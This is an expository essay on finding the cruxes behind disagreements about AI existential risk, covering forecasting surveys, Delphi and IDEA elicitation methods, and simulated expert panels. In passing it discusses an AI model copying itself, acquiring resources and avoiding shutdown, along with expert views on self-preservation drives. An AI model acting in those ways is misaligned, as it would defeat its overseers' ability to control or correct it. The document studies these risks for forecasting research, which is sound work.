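# Which Disagreements About AI Risk Are Worth Resolving, and How to Find Them

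## What a crux is, and the kinds of disagreement about AI risk

In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The median was 0.12% in a second group, made up mainly of superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

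Laboratories and governments have to decide now how much caution AI development needs, but the people who might advise them have risk estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100. Some researchers therefore look for smaller questions that underlie this disagreement, hoping that a few can be answered within years instead of decades.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question they care about, called the *ultimate question*. In much of the work on AI risk, the ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

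Whether a question is a crux depends on the person. For the worried participants in the 2023 project, one of the strongest cruxes was whether major powers would go to war by 2030. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggested that these participants may have thought a war would speed up investment in AI. The question would not be a crux for someone who saw no such link, even if they thought a war would be terrible.

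A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and on which both of their conclusions depend. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In its standard example, two people disagree about school uniforms. The one in favour thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would change their mind about uniforms after learning they were wrong about this effect, the claim that uniforms have it is a double crux.

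CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone has checked the facts, because the two people now agree about what would follow from either answer. It recommends that they define their terms, list their own cruxes separately, compare the lists, and then imagine each possible answer to see whether it would really change their minds. This doesn't always yield a single statement. CFAR allows that someone may have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. Someone whose view of AI risk depends on several co-cruxes in this way will not change their mind much because of any one answer.

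### Beliefs before and after an answer

In the uniforms case each person flips from yes to no. Views about AI risk mostly come as probabilities, so the idea needs a version that works by degrees. Write U for the event that the catastrophe happens and c for the event that the crux turns out "yes". The probability of U on the assumption that c is true, written P(U|c), is a *conditional forecast*. Anyone whose probabilities fit together must satisfy

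P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The person's estimate today is the average of the two estimates they would hold after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

Karger gives an example from the 2023 project. One crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. A "yes" would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Across 100,000 possible futures, a 0.1% risk means 100 catastrophes. The answer would be "yes" in 1,000 of those futures, and 10 of them would end in catastrophe. That leaves 90 catastrophes among the other 99,000 futures, or about 0.091%. So a "no" would lower the sceptics' estimate only from 0.1% to 0.091%.

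A 1% chance of going up by 0.9 percentage points cancels a 99% chance of going down by about 0.009 points. The same balance holds for every coherent person and every question, since under the formula the probability-weighted average of the later estimates equals the present one. A person can be nearly sure of becoming slightly less worried, as these sceptics were, but only if this is balanced by a small chance of becoming much more worried. Someone who expects, on average, to end up more worried should already have raised their estimate. A coherent person can expect their estimate to move, but can't expect it to rise or fall on average. A good crux is one for which the expected size of the move is large.

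The rule limits what people can expect of their own beliefs, but not what they can expect of each other's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group would become less worried if the METR finding did not appear. A sceptic who is almost certain that it won't appear should therefore expect this to happen. A worried participant who thinks the finding more likely has less reason to expect it.

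By the same figures, this question falls far short of a double crux. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, a twentieth of the other group's median. For a single question to explain the whole gap, both sides would have to agree on the risk given each answer, say 25% if c is true and 0.1% if it is false. Then one side would need to give c a probability of about 80% and the other about 0.1%. This is mathematically possible, but it would mean an 800-fold disagreement about something that people could soon check. The institute makes a similar point informally, arguing that if one question could be expected to greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

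### Four kinds of disagreement

A new observation can help only with some disagreements, so it pays to know what kind one is facing.

Some disagreements are about *definitions*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, which collects anonymous expert judgements over repeated rounds. The study counted as catastrophic any harm above a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, along with some less tangible harms of comparable scale. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths had produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The panels contained different sorts of people, so the definitions can't explain all of the difference, but a reader who saw only the word "catastrophe"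 would badly misjudge how much the two groups disagree. People settle this kind of dispute by agreeing on terms rather than by observation, and CFAR remarks that the disagreement often disappears once they do.

Disagreements about *facts* include those over the present state of the world, forecasts, and claims about what causes what. Observation is most useful for this kind of disagreement, though some cases take longer to settle than others. A measurement can settle a present fact, while a forecast can be checked by waiting. Causal claims are harder, since experiments usually test them in conditions unlike the ones people fear. Saeri and colleagues class their experts' disagreement over who is exposed to AI risks as largely factual, and think better evidence could in principle resolve it. Their panel split most sharply over the chance of the very worst outcomes, especially for risks such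 as misaligned AI, which have no past cases to count.

People can also disagree about *how far to trust long theoretical arguments*. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its worried participants were more willing to put weight on arguments with several steps of logic. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, though they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One reason for caution is that doubts about each step compound. If a conclusion needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, there is a 26% chance that all six hold.

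Readers who commented on the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One argued that the worried side has to rely on theory because it predicts a break with precedent, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another noted that the worried group's summary of its position began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right. On that view, multiplying the probabilities of the steps counts against the optimists. Both sides seem to have a chain of steps in mind and to disagree about which outcome is the default.

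Observation can help resolve this only indirectly, by replacing a theoretical step with a demonstrated fact or by building up a record over the years of whose style of reasoning produces better forecasts. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will have answers by 2030, but the institute leaves open how much success on those questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

That leaves disagreements about *values*. Saeri and colleagues found their experts divided over which organisations bear responsibility for which risks. They judged this division largely normative, meaning that it depends on where people think liability ought to sit, and more data would not settle it. Two people can also agree on the probability of catastrophe but differ over how much present benefit to give up to reduce it. Measurement can inform that argument and may change someone's mind, but it cannot resolve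 it.

### What surveys of experts show

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to count these kinds of disagreement. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series on science and technology, instead of questionnaires. Several language models broke each guest's case into premises. The models then compared conflicting pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk (7,526 pairs in the 2026 version of the study) and looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the others were resolved.

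| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. The guests spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them comparatively little. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

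This is encouraging for anyone looking for cruxes, since evidence can bear on forecasts and causal claims. But podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and people often leave their values unspoken. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises to reduce that second problem. The scheme also has no category for trust in long arguments, so it would not separately classify a dispute between two guests who accepted every premise and differed only in how much weight to give the whole argument.

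Surveys that question experts directly give a rougher picture. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe). The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and thought future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off if they misbehave. The other saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation.

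Safety researchers agreed much less than academics or people in industry that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.29, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. The three groups were much closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, averaging 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The safety group had no more than about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also gathered the answers before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the 42% who agreed that AI scientists that outperform humans were too far off to worry about may well be a smaller share now.

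Field attributes the disagreement to unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read the safety literature. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, their views hardly shifted. The 2023 project is stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, could summarise the opposing case well, and stayed sceptical.

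Experts also differ over which danger deserves the most attention. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name three top concerns, the most popular choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests they are not. That is hard to reconcile with Field's 77%, though the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A researcher can think catastrophe worth some concern and still name misinformation first. That researcher may have a different ultimate question, and therefore different cruxes.

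*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across its questions about AI's future. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Good answers would therefore be useful even to experts who already agree.

A later round of the same panel, in May and June 2026, suggests they might want to know how fast AI will progress by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasters still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one that large occurred.

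### Three tests for a crux

A question can be somebody's crux and still not be worth answering. The answer also has to change people's beliefs, and researchers use an informativeness score to estimate by how much. The METR question scored poorly for the sceptics because they were almost sure of the answer in advance.

The answer also has to be able to change a decision, which is what decision theorists try to capture when they calculate the value of information. Rodriguez raised this point when Karger described the long-run forecasts of the two groups in the 2023 project. Their median estimates of the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, and Rodriguez thought many of the same precautions would make sense on either view.

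Finally, the answer has to come in time to inform safety policy. The institute asked both groups when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Few questions separate the two sides so widely, but if the sceptics are right, the answer will come centuries too late to help anyone now choosing a policy.

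## How a Delphi process works, round by round

The obvious people to ask for a list of candidate cruxes are those who have studied AI risk for years. A meeting is a poor way to ask them because junior people defer to senior ones, people shift their estimates towards the first number mentioned, and someone who has defended a position aloud may not want to abandon it in front of colleagues.

In a Delphi process, experts answer a questionnaire privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, all without meeting. In adversarial collaboration, by contrast, people who disagree work together to specify what evidence would change each of their minds. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of Delphi: nobody learns who gave which answer, the answers from one round go back to the group in the next, and a statistical score, such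 as the median, represents the group's opinion.

The first published Delphi study came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported an experiment from the early 1950s that had stayed secret for about a decade. They used five questionnaires to ask seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360.

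The highest answer was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody has ever been able to check the figure, so the experts may have converged on the wrong number.

### The panel and the first estimates

A facilitator runs the process and begins by choosing the panel. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, states the method's underlying assumption that group forecasts are generally more accurate than individual ones. This is more plausible when the members know different things. If ten panellists have the same training and read the same papers, they will probably make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers won't remove those mistakes.

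Most of the research on how people run Delphi studies comes from medicine. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies and reports that panels usually number in the low double digits, which makes the 272-expert study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues very large. Methodologists advise facilitators to choose panelists for their different backgrounds and not to let each recruit suggest the next, since people tend to suggest those they already know. If one profession outnumbers the others, its views will dominate the median. Mixed panels also reach consensus on fewer questions than uniform ones, so a facilitator can get more agreement by inviting similar people.

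Each panellist then gives an estimate, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. This guards against anchoring on another panellist's number. The reasons help the facilitator notice when panellists have read a word such as "catastrophe" differently, and clarify the question for the next round.

The wording of questions can affect the answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation to keep each item to 25 words. They also cite work by Markmann and colleagues in which longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate answers. A cluster of answers near the middle of the scale may therefore mean that people found the question hard to follow. Question order can also affect the answers, so some facilitators randomise it.

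### The summary and the second round

The facilitator now summarises the estimates and the main arguments, without names. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Olaf Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a classic version of this step, in which experts answer four questionnaires and anyone whose answer lies outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) must either defend it or reconsider.

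Suppose seven panellists give estimates of 2%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 60%. The median is 8% and the interquartile range runs from 5% to 12%, so the facilitator asks the panellists at 2% and 60% to explain their answers. If the one at 60% knows of a worrying test result that the others have missed, everyone now hears about it, without knowing whether it came from a professor or a student. If that panellist misread the question, the others learn that too.

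But under this rule, people at the edges have to do more work than those in the middle. The panellist at 60% has to write a defence each time, and can avoid it by moving to 12%, while the one at 8% can repeat that answer without offering any argument. Schifano and Niederberger list this among the shortcuts respondents may take, with some moving towards the majority just so the study will end. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, asked whether the person running a study encourages conformity or dissent between rounds. The answer depends heavily on what goes into the summary.

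Most facilitators feed back numbers, and fewer pass on the panel's reasons. Some practitioners prefer reasons, because people who see a median may be tempted to side with the majority before thinking about why it holds its view. But reasons are harder to summarise fairly. Of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 62% did not report how they had analysed the open-ended answers, so a reader can't tell which arguments the facilitator left out. Reasons are still more valuable than numbers for anyone looking for cruxes, because medians can show that people disagree about a risk, but only people's arguments can suggest which smaller question the disagreement depends on.

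Experiments give some idea of how much feedback influences people's answers. Barrios and colleagues found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the summary showed agreement above 75% than when it showed less. Below the consensus threshold, some seemed to vote against the majority on purpose. In an experiment by Meijering and Tobi, experts who could see their own previous answer changed it less often, but this had no detectable effect on the final level of consensus.

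When a panel contains both worried people and sceptics, a facilitator could also show each camp's answers separately. Brookes and colleagues found that this kind of feedback brought different groups of participants closer together, but MacLennan and colleagues could not confirm this in another randomised comparison.

### When to stop

The facilitator can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel agrees, or when people stop changing their answers. Agreement is the usual goal in medicine, where a panel may have to produce a guideline. Dalkey and Helmer also describe the purpose in their abstract as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus". After reviewing the literature, von der Gracht (2012) holds instead that consensus is something to measure in a Delphi study but not the technique's aim.

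Researchers who do aim for consensus have to define it, and von der Gracht counted 15 types of measure. The most common is percentage agreement, which 81% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review used. Typical cut-offs are 70%, 75% and 80%, but *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews, found one in which they ranged from 20% to 100%. Someone who picks the definition after seeing the answers can usually find one that the panel satisfies, yet researchers often don't report having fixed theirs in advance. According to the same paper, the share of studies that reported doing so was 88.9% in one review but between 43% and 47% in three others.

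The choice can reverse the verdict. Imagine that ten experts rate the importance of testing AI models for the ability to copy themselves, on a scale from 1 to 9, and give these answers:

9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 3, 2, 1

Under one possible rule, the panel has reached consensus if at least 70% of its members give a rating of 7 or more. Seven of the ten do, so by this rule the panel agrees that the tests are important. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, the protocol for a medical Delphi study, uses a stricter rule, which also requires that no more than 15% give a rating of 3 or less. Three of the ten (30%) do, so by this rule there is no consensus. The stricter rule gives the more informative result here because the panel has split into two camps with nobody between them.

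Researchers sometimes have reasonable grounds for a lenient rule, but these can make the result hard to interpret. *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation*, a Canadian study, used a low cut-off of 70% because disagreement was expected among participants from varied organisations whose goals might conflict. The length of the scale also matters. Lange and colleagues compared scales of three, five and nine points with a 75% cut-off, and found the least consensus with five points and the most with nine, partly because the definitions counted different numbers of scale points as agreement.

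A panel's answers can be stable even when its members disagree. If the ten experts give the same ratings in the next round, another round is unlikely to bring them closer. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) ran groups through six rounds to find out when this happens, and their answers became stable after the fourth. Some methodologists recommend continuing until a panel is both stable and in agreement, which may never happen if the disagreement is real. A stable split is useful for finding cruxes. The three dissenters have seen the majority's arguments and kept their view, so their written defence of it is a good place to look.

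*Development of Principles for Health-Related Information on Social Media* reports that researchers have little agreement on how to measure stability, though they most consistently advise weighted kappa. This statistic measures how well each person's answers match from one round to the next, beyond what chance would produce, and counts large changes more heavily than small ones. The study's team could not use it because they had reworded the items between rounds. Rewording a question is the best way to correct a misreading, but it makes the rounds harder to compare.

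Dropouts can distort either measure. If the three dissenters leave, the remaining seven all agree, although nobody has changed their mind. A report should therefore include how many people left and what they had answered.

Some variants of Delphi don't seek agreement. A policy Delphi aims to map the range of judgements for policymakers, as the University of Education Schwäbisch Gmünd's *Delphi variants* explains. Other variants change the timing. In a real-time Delphi, participants see the arguments as they come in and can revise their answers at any point. Schifano and Niederberger cite comparisons that found no significant difference in the overall result.

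### The IDEA protocol and AI-enabled cyberattacks

A panel that estimates quantities doesn't need to vote, and the widely used IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines estimates instead. Experts first investigate the question and make private estimates. They then discuss one another's anonymous answers with a facilitator and make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the results. The discussion reintroduces some deference, but the private second estimate limits this because a person can stay quiet in the discussion and still write down what they think.

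IDEA asks for each quantity in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who start with a best estimate tend to anchor on it and give too narrow a range. Asking for the extremes first makes them consider how things could turn out differently. The last step makes the ranges comparable. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 30% and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 20% and 50%. An analyst who wants everyone's 90% range can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 15% to 60%. This is only an approximation, but it is better than directly comparing ranges given with different levels of confidence.

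SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, adopted the protocol because there is so little historical data on harm from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the approach, in which each estimate consists of a most likely value and a confidence interval. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one of these models, on ransomware, with a discussion in between.

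Each model calculates expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Small changes compound, so if AI raised all four factors by a fifth, expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The chance of success depends on several steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, so the ransomware model has ten risk factors in total.

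The experts received an estimate of each factor for a world without AI. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a cybersecurity benchmark, but nothing harder. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. At three minutes each, these would take two and a half hours, and an expert who answered all four IDEA questions every time would write down 200 numbers. Experts could easily tire, so their later answers may deserve less trust than their earlier ones.

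For each of the nine experts, SaferAI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew random values from the ranges the expert had given and multiplied them to get a total. SaferAI then pooled the results, so the experts did not need to agree. Pooling preserves disagreement that an average would hide. If half of a panel expects about $10 million of damage and half expects about $1 billion, the pooled distribution has a peak near each figure, while the average of $505 million is far from both.

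The experts differed most on quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and less on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark task got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they hope that publishing such detailed figures will help experts find where they disagree. Two people whose totals differ tenfold can compare their ten factors, and if nearly all of the gap comes from one factor, it is a good candidate for a crux.

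### Language models in place of experts

A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and experts are expensive, so SaferAI also asked language models playing the part of experts for estimates. The models' probability estimates were close to the human panel's. When estimating quantities, the models often predicted much smaller effects from AI than the humans did, and they expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI.

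Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Scalable Delphi*, automating the whole process. Five copies of a language model each received a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave estimates with reasons. Another copy wrote the anonymous summary, and the five then revised their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tried this on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the scores of other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other scores missed by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most or all of their predictive power, so the panels had been using relevant knowledge, not just patterns in the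 numbers.

They then repeated three studies that human experts had already done. The first was an earlier SaferAI study, in which two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed by 16.6 points. A match within 5 points is impressive, but the human panels were so far apart that a model could agree closely with one and badly with the other.

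The second was SaferAI's ransomware study. The models' estimates again tracked the humans' well on probabilities but diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers. The models also gave strangely low figures for ransom payments, and their written reasons revealed a misreading. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panellists on each model started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Written reasons should expose this kind of misreading, and a simulated panel can redo the question the same day.

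The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the humans. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the models' forecasts were close to the human panels' on questions near familiar baselines, but diverged from them over long horizons and at high levels of AI capability. Questions about existential risk from AI involve both long horizons and high AI capability.

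Even perfect agreement with human panels would not show that the models are right, because nobody knows the true answers to these questions and the humans could be wrong. The benchmark test has known answers, but predicting an AI's score on a set of exercises is much easier than predicting how much damage criminals will do with the AI. The ice-sheet study also appeared before the models' training data ended, so that data may include its results.

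Simulated panels are also hard to use for studying disagreement, because a malware analyst and a compliance officer simulated by the same model tend to give similar answers. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after reading the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and still by 4.4 after the summary. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a simulated panel is a poor guide to uncertainty, and that comparing different models works better.

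## How far Delphi panels converge, and whether that makes them right

Panels of human experts usually end up closer together than they started. In RAND's early experiments, Dalkey found that a wide spread of first-round answers in most cases shrank steadily over the following rounds. Occasionally the answers clustered around two values instead, as if the panel contained two schools of thought.

A Delphi panel's estimates can converge without the group's answer becoming more accurate, and the panelists who change their minds may be the ones who knew the most.

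Suppose the true answer to a question is 30%, and five panellists start at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%. After learning that the median is 10%, they revise their answers to 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 15%. The range has narrowed from 25 points to 7, but the median is still 10%, and the only panellist who had the right answer has moved away from it.

Now suppose this person stays at 30% and gives a good reason, and the others move up to 15%, 18%, 20% and 20%. The gap has fallen only to 15 points, so the panel has converged less. But the median has doubled to 20%, which is much closer to the truth.

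When panel members move towards the median without crossing it, the median stays the same. If the spread halves this way, the panel agrees more, but its central estimate is no more or less accurate than in the first round.

### Does the group's answer improve?

Researchers can test whether convergence makes a panel right only with questions that have known answers. In 1968, RAND collected about 13,000 answers from 14 groups to some 350 questions that anyone could look up in an almanac, and compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. The anonymous groups tended to be more accurate, but Sackman pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant and that the discussion groups had leaders picked at random.

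He had a similar complaint about a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, which supporters of Delphi often cited. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups beat the discussion groups. But the discussion groups had no leader and had to give each indicator a fixed amount of time, whether or not they had finished. Campbell also didn't check whether extending past trends would have done as well. In another study, by Farquhar, groups estimated the work needed for a complex piece of software, and those that met face to face did substantially better than those using Delphi.

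Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Against "statistical groups", in which researchers combine the answers of people who never interact, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured ways of running a group.

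If Delphi were no better than combining separate answers, and each study with a clear winner were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1% of the time. The evidence that it beats discussion is much weaker, because it would win at least five of six studies by chance about 11% of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and researchers may not have published studies that found no difference.

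The experiments also differed from Delphi as its inventors conceived it. Rowe and Wright note that researchers often failed to control how expert the panellists were or what kind of feedback they received. They think a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better than the laboratory versions. But the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

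Woudenberg was harsher in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of collecting judgements, and thought panels reached consensus mainly because showing everyone the median pressured them to conform. Neither he nor Rowe and Wright found that Delphi beats other structured methods. They differ over whether it beats simple averaging, and Rowe and Wright's count of 12 to two on that question is hard to dismiss.

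Sackman went further than either. He examined about 150 Delphi studies, called the method unreliable in principle and probably in practice, and recommended that nobody use it until experiments had established its basic principles. He admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong. For short questions with checkable answers, the later count suggests he was too severe. His objection is stronger for long-range forecasts, because nobody can know how well a method performs on questions whose answers aren't yet known.

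A panel can converge on a wrong forecast even when the forecast is short-range. Before the American presidential election of 1952, seven panellists went through four rounds and agreed that Adlai Stevenson would win. Dwight Eisenhower won easily. One failure is little evidence about a method's average accuracy, but anyone who had based their confidence in the forecast on the panel's agreement would have been badly misled.

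### Who moves, and why

When Delphi works as intended, the better-informed panellists keep their answers while the others move towards them. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) calls a change "virtuous" if it brings a person's judgement closer to the truth. Whether most changes are virtuous depends on what leads people to revise their answers.

Sackman drew attention to a 1930s experiment in which people's forecasts converged after they were given false figures. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States, which then had about 35,000 members. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He later gave the same people past membership figures that he had multiplied by five. The middle half of their new answers ran from 160,000 to 180,000.

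The spread had fallen by a factor of 45, but the group was confidently wrong. Before seeing the false figures, 21% of the participants had answered 50,000 or less. Afterwards only 2% did, so most of those who had been close to the correct answer had moved away from it. A second group, which received the correct figures, also converged, and the middle half of its answers fell between 33,000 and 38,000. Someone who saw only the two final spreads couldn't have told which group had received the correct figures.

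McGregor's participants believed what they took to be official statistics, which is more reasonable than following a panel's median. A closer parallel to conformity comes from the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a single point of light and asked how far it moved. The light was still but seemed to drift. People who judged alone gave quite different distances. When two or three of them heard one another's answers, their estimates converged within a few rounds. Sackman suspected that many Delphi panels converge in the same way.

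This comparison works best for questions on which panellists have little evidence. Someone estimating next year's sales of computer chips can look up this year's, which gives them some basis for keeping their estimate when the panel's median differs. Someone estimating the chance of human extinction has much less to go on, so the median may look like the most reliable number available, even though it comes from people with just as little evidence.

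If arguments persuaded panelists, adding them to the feedback should increase convergence. Sackman cites Dalkey's finding that medians alone produced as much consensus as medians with reasons. This supports Sackman's suspicion, but almanac questions leave little to argue about, and reasons could matter more on a subject such as AI risk.

Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to agree. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research from social psychology and concluded that panellists still feel pushed towards consensus, partly because they want to fit in and partly because they treat other people's answers as evidence. Anonymous answers can still sound confident, and Bolger and Wright warn that panellists may take confidence as a sign of status, though it may be a poor guide to expertise.

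Another approach is to ask people why they changed their scores. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) did this in three medical Delphi surveys and gathered 2,298 reasons. The most common was having had time to reflect (482 mentions). Next was "vicarious thinking", or considering the question from someone else's point of view (424 mentions), and 291 of those mentions came from seeing other participants' scores.

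Time to reflect is a legitimate reason to change an answer, and it suggests that some people would change theirs even without seeing feedback. But these reasons are self-reported. Few people would write that they wanted to agree with everyone else, and some may have wanted to without noticing.

### How to detect conformity and dropout

Dropout can produce a consensus even if only some of the dissenters leave. Suppose 100 experts rate an item and 16 of them are more than one point from the median. The panel has not reached consensus under a rule that requires 90% to be within one point. If 21 people then drop out, including nine of the dissenters, seven of the remaining 79 (9%) still dissent, so the panel now meets the rule.

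A facilitator can easily check how much of the convergence comes from people dropping out. They can compare the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed, then recalculate the first-round spread using only the people who finished. Any convergence that remains must come from people changing their answers.

Conformity is harder to spot, because a panellist who changes an answer to fit in fills in the questionnaire the same way as one persuaded by a good argument. The cleanest test is to have some panellists, chosen at random, answer twice without seeing a summary of the group's answers. If their answers change as much as everyone else's, the feedback didn't cause the change. A facilitator can also show some panellists only the median and others the median with the reasons, which separates the effect of the number from the effect of the arguments.

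The facilitator can also include a few questions with known answers to see whether people move because they started far from the truth or because they started far from the median. If accurate outliers move toward the median as readily as inaccurate ones, the panel is conforming. This result might not carry over to the panel's other questions, where the experts may know less and find the median more persuasive.

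### The 272-expert study of AI risk

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risks.

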